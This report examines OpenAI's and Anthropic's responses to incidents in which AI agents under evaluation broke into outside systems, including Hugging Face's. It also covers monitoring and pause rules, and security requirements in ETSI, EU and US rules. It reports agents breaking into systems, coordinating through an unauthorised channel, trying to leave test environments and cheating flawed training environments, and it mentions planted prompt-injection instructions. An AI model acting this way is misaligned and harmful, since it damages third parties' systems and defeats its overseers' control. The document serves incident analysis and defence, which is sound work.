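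OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to the agents under test and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after one of its internal services failed. The leaders handling it didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Their staff repaired the service, the tests resumed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face six days later.

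The people handling the July incident underestimated what the behaviour could lead to, so they did too little in response. Of the five steps of awareness, they had knowledge and some recognition but went wrong at assessment. A general lack of security awareness can't explain this, because they worked at a leading laboratory and had monitoring tools. The May observation might have corrected their assessment if it had reached them.

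### What the two companies changed

OpenAI now sends automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, it expects the people on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff no longer need to prove that a test is dangerous before they stop it. In June, staff had traced the alert to real activity, so the new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the definitions of that category as still in development.

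OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement afterwards, and for its review it had tuned the monitors to the kinds of behaviour involved. How well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour is unknown. Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents and found that some new monitors would have missed the most serious one. These monitors read the model's written reasoning, in which the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated.

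Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers must check that the test system is properly isolated before every evaluation, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run so they can end it if the model crosses those limits. They should also confirm that each task can be solved.

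OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other through an unauthorised channel. An impossible task is a reliability problem because the test doesn't measure what it should, but the figures suggest that it can also lead an agent to try things it was never meant to do. Ordinary developers can test for this. The shop's developer, for example, could give her agent a refund that the payment system always rejects, and see whether it reports the failure or looks for another way to pay the customer.

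Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This effort began in April, before the July disclosures, and most teams had met its goals by early summer. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners. All four incidents it later analysed happened in evaluations built by one such partner.

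Another change from April shows how a company can make developers deal with test results. Models learn partly by earning rewards for completing tasks in practice environments, and a flawed environment can reward cheating. Anthropic stopped changes to these environments for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and repair them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after someone had fixed it. Majumdar and colleagues recommend this kind of follow-up. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

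The table shows where some of the changes stood at the end of August. Several were still plans.

| Change | Company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training of the latest models intended for release | OpenAI | Some research resuming, largest planned training run on hold |
| Pause within 30 minutes unless a severe alert proves false | OpenAI | Introduced |
| Clearer rules on who responds and who can stop or restart work | OpenAI | In preparation |
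| Pause in outside security evaluations of unreleased models | Anthropic | Over, with new rules for testers |
| Automatic blocking when a model tries to leave a test environment | Anthropic | In use |
| Stricter criteria for dismissing a warning about a training environment | Anthropic | In preparation |

These documents are good evidence that the companies paused work, moved staff and wrote new rules, although outsiders can't check every detail. They don't show whether developers' habits changed. To show that, OpenAI could publish how many severe alerts its staff received and how many led to a pause within 30 minutes. Anthropic could repeat its check on newly built training environments. If the share with problems fell from 10% to 3% under the same criteria, that would probably mean developers were building them more carefully.

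Some of the changes, like a fixed limit on refunds, don't depend on habits. For example, Anthropic is building controls that prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

In a later assessment, Anthropic tested models on a simulated version of its most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain the drop, but it found no single cause of the original behaviour and warns that simulated results may not carry over to real systems. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the new procedures worked.

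### What incident reviews examine

A review can correct only the mistakes it covers. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May, in June and on 5 July came before that period, so the public account of how staff handled them comes mainly from OpenAI.

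The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, as well as run the models and read complete transcripts. Interviews could reveal why the people on call in June let the evaluation continue. If they feared delaying the project, managers would have to change how they treat delays. If they didn't know they were allowed to stop the evaluation, a clear rule would help. If they misunderstood the behaviour, they needed training or a specialist to call.

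Anthropic has agreed to a METR investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to employees. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January 2026.

One company's report can also prompt another to examine its own systems. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic began its review two days after that disclosure, when the earliest incident in its first report had gone unnoticed for about three months. This is stronger evidence for learning from incidents than the classroom exercise by Feffer and colleagues, because Anthropic searched its own records and found incidents. However, the match was unusually close, since Anthropic was running the same kind of test on the same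 kind of model. A developer at a bank might read about the incident and see no connection to her work.

Developers can also draw the wrong lesson from a first report. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real. A developer who read only the July report might check her network settings but never test how her agent behaves when those settings are wrong. Anthropic's pre-release checks had a similar gap, and the company has tried to close it by adding tests such as a misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

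### Smaller firms

A shop with five developers and no security staff can't move 150 engineers to security or keep somebody on duty all night. It also has no red team, so a weakness may go unnoticed until a customer complains or the accounts don't add up.

In a small firm where everyone sits in the same room, warnings are less likely to get lost between departments, and the developer who notices a strange refund may be able to switch off the agent herself. But she may also have a deadline for a new feature, which could make her reluctant to stop the agent. The firm should therefore decide in advance who can stop it, who takes over when that person is on holiday, and what has to happen before it goes back into service.

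An automatic stop can partly replace staff on duty. If an attacker gets a €150 refund every minute, a 30-minute delay costs the shop €4,500, and an eight-hour delay overnight costs €72,000. A rule that pauses refunds after ten unusual refunds limits the loss to €1,500. The rule will sometimes stop legitimate refunds too, so the shop has to weigh fraud losses against annoyed customers.

Small firms rely heavily on what larger ones publish, though they still have to test their own systems. Microsoft has published 20 documents since January 2026 that explain the limits of particular products and how customers should use them safely. These help a small firm only if someone there has time to read them and turn the advice into tests. One developer could spend an hour a month reading about recent incidents, choose one that could happen at the firm, and add a test for it to those the team runs before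 each release.

Before it first lets the agent pay refunds, the shop could also hire an outside red team for a few days. It should book the team early enough to leave time for fixes. If the report arrives the day before the launch, the developers will have to either delay the launch or ignore most of the findings.

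## What do laws and standards require?

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their procedures after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Laws and standards can require precautions before such incidents happen, including from companies that would not take them voluntarily. Some rules require companies to teach their staff about the risks. Others require the system to be reliable and resistant to attack, and leave the company to work out what its staff need to know.

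### From guidance to a European standard

In its November 2023 guidelines for secure AI development, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asked organisations to make their staff aware of threats. According to the public-sector news site Wired-Gov, the NCSC produced the guidelines with CISA, the US cyber security agency. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) reports that 19 international partners endorsed them.

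The Code builds on these guidelines. The government consulted on it between May and August 2024 and published it on 31 January 2025. From the start, the government planned to submit the Code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and the full European standard, EN 304 223, that December.

The standard kept the Code's Principle 1, "Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks", and changed only the spelling in the provisions under it. The two documents differ in reach, because national standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

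### What ETSI wants companies to teach

Under provision 5.1.1-1, a company's security training must cover AI security, and the company must review this content regularly, for example when a substantial new threat appears. The training must also fit each person's role. At the online shop, staff who handle complaints might learn to spot an email with planted instructions, while the agent's developer learns how such an email could reach the payment system.

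All staff also have to keep up with the latest AI-related threats and any proposed defences. Including defences is sensible, because the developers Mink and colleagues interviewed had often heard about attacks from sources that didn't mention defences. ETSI recommends spreading the news through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters, and claims that this "will ensure broad dissemination and understanding". Sending a newsletter can ensure that people receive it, but they may not read it, as with the hospital employees who closed a training page within ten seconds.

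ETSI's provision for developers, 5.1.1-2.2, requires employers to train them in secure coding and system design specific to AI, with a focus on preventing weaknesses in algorithms, models and the software around them. Most of the developers in the interview studies had never had such training. However, ETSI sets no minimum length for the training and doesn't require anyone to check what developers learned.

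Principle 1 also covers only security, so a company could follow it completely without telling its developers that an agent may give two different answers to the same email. ETSI is firmer about informing users than developers. Whoever runs a system must give users guidance on its limitations and possible failures.

### Systems that have to withstand attacks and failures

Under provision 5.1.2-2 of Principle 2, developers and system operators (the organisations that run a system) must ensure that the system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This covers both attack-resilience and reliability. The shop counts as both a developer and an operator because it built its agent around an existing model and runs it.

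ETSI doesn't define how much a system has to withstand. If 12 of 200 planted instructions trigger a refund, the shop could argue that its agent withstood 94% of the attacks, and others could reasonably disagree. A single limit for every system would make little sense, since more errors are acceptable in a chatbot that only quotes opening hours than in an agent that pays out money. But without any limit, each company decides for itself what "withstand" means.

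Other provisions are easier to turn into tasks. A company may give a system only the permissions it needs and has to assess the risk of each, so the shop would have to ask whether its agent needs permission to pay refunds of any size. The team has to analyse threats, and do so again when it adds or changes a setting. It has to test the agent before release and re-run evaluations on any released model it plans to use, so it can't rely only on the laboratory's results. It also has to have an incident plan and test it.

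ETSI's threat modelling examples are less helpful to the shop. They are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). A team that didn't train its own model might dismiss all three, as it might with ALTAI's examples. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the standard's introduction but not in this list.

### "Shall", "should" and who is bound

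In the Code and the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers "shall" test a system before release and "should" use independent testers, so a company could leave all its security testing to the people who built the system and still meet the requirement.

The UK government makes clear in its definitions that a "shall" in a voluntary document binds only those who choose to follow it. The same is true of ETSI's European standard. Estonia has adopted it, but adoption by a national standards body doesn't turn a standard into law, and the Estonian catalogue entry lists no directive or regulation behind it.

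Contracts can still make ETSI's standard binding. ETSI tells companies to examine any outside provider they work with, and recommends ensuring that the provider follows the standard too. If a small firm sold an AI agent to a supermarket chain that followed the standard, the chain might write the same requirements into the contract, and the firm could then have to train its developers.

### What an assessor could check

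ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate AI systems against the standard's provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. The value of these evaluations will depend largely on what evidence assessors can accept as proof. For four of the provisions, the table lists a record that a company could easily produce and a check that would give an assessor more information. The checks are illustrations, not ETSI's criteria.

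| Provision | Easy record | More revealing check |
|---|---|---|
| Training includes AI security | Slides with the date of the last review | See whether the slides cover an attack on a system like the company's |
| Developers learn secure AI design | Attendance list | Ask a developer to draw her own system and mark where untrusted text enters |
| The system has only the permissions it needs | Written access policy | Try to get a refund above the limit from a test copy of the agent |
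| The system withstands attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | Statement in the design document | Send hostile and unusual emails, cut off the payment system, and count the failures |

An assessor who accepted only records that are easy to produce would learn only that the company keeps its records in order. More revealing checks take longer and require someone who understands AI systems, so they will make assessments more expensive.

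The results also go out of date. In announcing another specification, TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. The specification sets out a method for automated, ongoing assessment. The method would suit the shop's hostile emails, which a program could resend every time the laboratory changes its model. It would suit attendance lists just as well, so companies may automate whatever is easiest to count.

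Even a thorough assessment would leave some risk. The standard warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, was less cautious when the standard came out, saying that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design (ETSI, 2026).

### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

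The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main rules on attacks and malfunctions apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy, and systems in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I.

The shop's refund agent probably belongs to neither group. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment clarifies that systems used only for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A bank's model for approving personal loans, however, is high-risk.

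The bank's developers therefore have to meet the legal requirements reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 15*. A high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and has to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider has to state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

On reliability, the system has to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself and its surroundings. Backups and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. For example, if the service that supplies applicants' incomes goes down, the bank's software could pass applications to staff instead of scoring them without that information.

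On security, Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and tampering with pre-trained components. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it seems to fit the description of inputs designed to make a model err. A data scientist at the bank who wants time to test for evasion can now cite the law's mention of it, which she couldn't do with a general code of ethics.

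She still can't look up how many attacks are allowed to succeed. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the three terms in its title. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, deciding whether accuracy thresholds suit the intended use or whether robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios requires judgement in context. The bank will have to choose its own limits and be ready to defend them, and it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million.

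Harmonised standards should eventually give more detail. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) was still a draft in July. ETSI's EN 304 223 is finished, but it has no listed link to the AI Act, so following it apparently doesn't create this presumption.

The Omnibus also makes a compliance shortcut more visible, as a copy of its text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* shows. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in that law. The shortcut doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so developers would still have to deal with reliability separately.

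Another amendment should help developers who build on someone else's system. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, it takes over the provider's legal duties. The original provider must then tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing where relevant. This could save the new developers from having to discover known faults themselves. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and cautious providers may do so routinely.

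### More time for high-risk systems

The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The table shows the new dates and the change to the Act's rule on AI literacy.

| Rule | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
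| AI literacy (Article 4) | Ensure a sufficient level, "to their best extent" | Support its development, with no specific level guaranteed |

The European Union says the rules were delayed mainly because both the standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the Commission had wanted to tie the start date to when such support was ready. The final text sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

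Article 15 will not apply to systems already in use before the deadline until their design changes significantly. This exemption would cover a loan model that the bank introduces in November 2027. If one unit of a product is lawfully on the market before the deadline, later units of the same design are exempt too. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

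This exemption avoids forcing companies to rebuild systems that work, but it also gives them a reason to avoid major fixes. Suppose the bank's developers discover in 2028 that applicants can fool the model, and that the best remedy is a new design. A significant change would bring the whole system under the high-risk rules, so a manager might choose a small patch instead, even though the developers know a redesign would work better.

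### What happened to the duty to teach staff

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the Act's closest equivalent to ETSI's Principle 1. AI literacy is roughly the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. Since February 2025, the article has applied to providers of AI systems and to organisations that use them, whether or not the system is high-risk, so it covers the shop.

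The old wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required companies to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among staff. The new text requires measures to "support the development" of literacy and specifies that companies need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. A&O Shearman calls this an obligation of means, which requires an effort but not a particular outcome. Making that effort is still compulsory, but authorities have lost most of their legal basis for asking whether developers know enough.

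The EU made the change because companies and others had reported that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it created an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. The explanation in the Omnibus doesn't discuss whether the old duty had improved anyone's knowledge. In return, the Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the Commission and member states have to support companies' efforts.

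Neither version of Article 4 mentions attacks or malfunctions. Companies have to consider people's technical knowledge and the context in which they will use the system, which is a reason to train the shop's developer differently from its sales staff. Still, a short course on writing good prompts might satisfy the article without covering prompt injection.

The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, can however fine the companies it supervises for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them, which appears to include the Article 4 duty. It mainly supervises companies whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, along with certain very large online platforms and search engines. The shop buys access to its model, so a national authority would supervise it.

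### The United States

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A, 2024) is a voluntary guide for developers that adds AI-specific advice to NIST's general framework for secure software. The framework recommends role-based training for everyone whose work contributes to secure development. The AI guide adds that this training should cover threats to AI models and possible defences.

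NIST also recommends that organisations periodically review their staff's proficiency. ETSI has no such provision under Principle 1. To follow NIST's advice properly, a company would need more than an attendance list. It would have to check whether the shop's developer can, for instance, recognise a planted instruction in a returns policy.

Some states are turning to audits. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires annual audits from 2028. These give a company a regular deadline, but how much its developers gain depends on whether the auditor tests systems or only reads records. An auditor who attacks a system can find failures for its developers to investigate.

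### Requiring awareness or requiring a result

A duty to train staff is specific, and a company can act on it immediately. Compliance is relatively cheap and possible even for a firm with five developers, and an inspector can check the records in an hour. But the records show only that training took place. Studies of courses give little reason to expect that attendance alone will change what developers do, and none of the evidence so far shows that ETSI's Principle 1 or Article 4 has made systems harder to attack.

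The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed its plan for a voluntary code and an international standard, and that between 83% and 90% supported each principle. These figures measure approval and were collected before anyone could have followed the final Code. People who answer a government consultation on AI security also tend to have a professional interest in the subject. Broad support may make companies more willing to adopt the Code, but it isn't evidence that awareness training works.

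Requiring a result gives developers a practical reason to learn. Most of the developers Mink and colleagues interviewed had no such reason. If a bank can't lawfully use its loan model until the model resists evasion, someone there will have to learn what evasion is. The evidence for this effect is indirect. For example, Deng and colleagues report extra effort from companies that expect regulation. Article 15 doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet, so its effect on them is unknown.

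A required result also needs a test that companies can't easily game. Suppose a regulator decided that at most 1% of attacks on a loan model may succeed. The bank would need about 300 independent attempts without a success, by the same calculation as for the shop's planted instructions. It could feasibly run that many, but it could also choose weak attacks. If the regulator published its own set of attacks, developers might learn to stop only those. Independent testers who keep changing their attacks would avoid both problems, which is a good argument for changing ETSI's "should" on independent testing to "shall", at least for systems that can do serious harm.

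A company can also meet a required result without all its developers understanding the risk, for example by setting a fixed limit on refunds. But suppose the limit covers only card refunds, and a new developer lets the agent hand out store credit. If she doesn't know why the limit exists, she may not think to extend it. Training is therefore still useful when a company must meet a required result, and developers will probably pay more attention to it if their own system has just failed a test.

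Researchers could use the EU's new dates to measure some of this. Between 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, Article 15 will apply to new loan models but not yet to new medical devices. They could test both kinds of system before and during these eight months to see whether attack-resilience and reliability improve more in the loan models. They would have to start before December 2027 to get a baseline. The comparison would be imperfect, because banks and device makers differ in many other ways, some companies will prepare early, and older systems are exempt.
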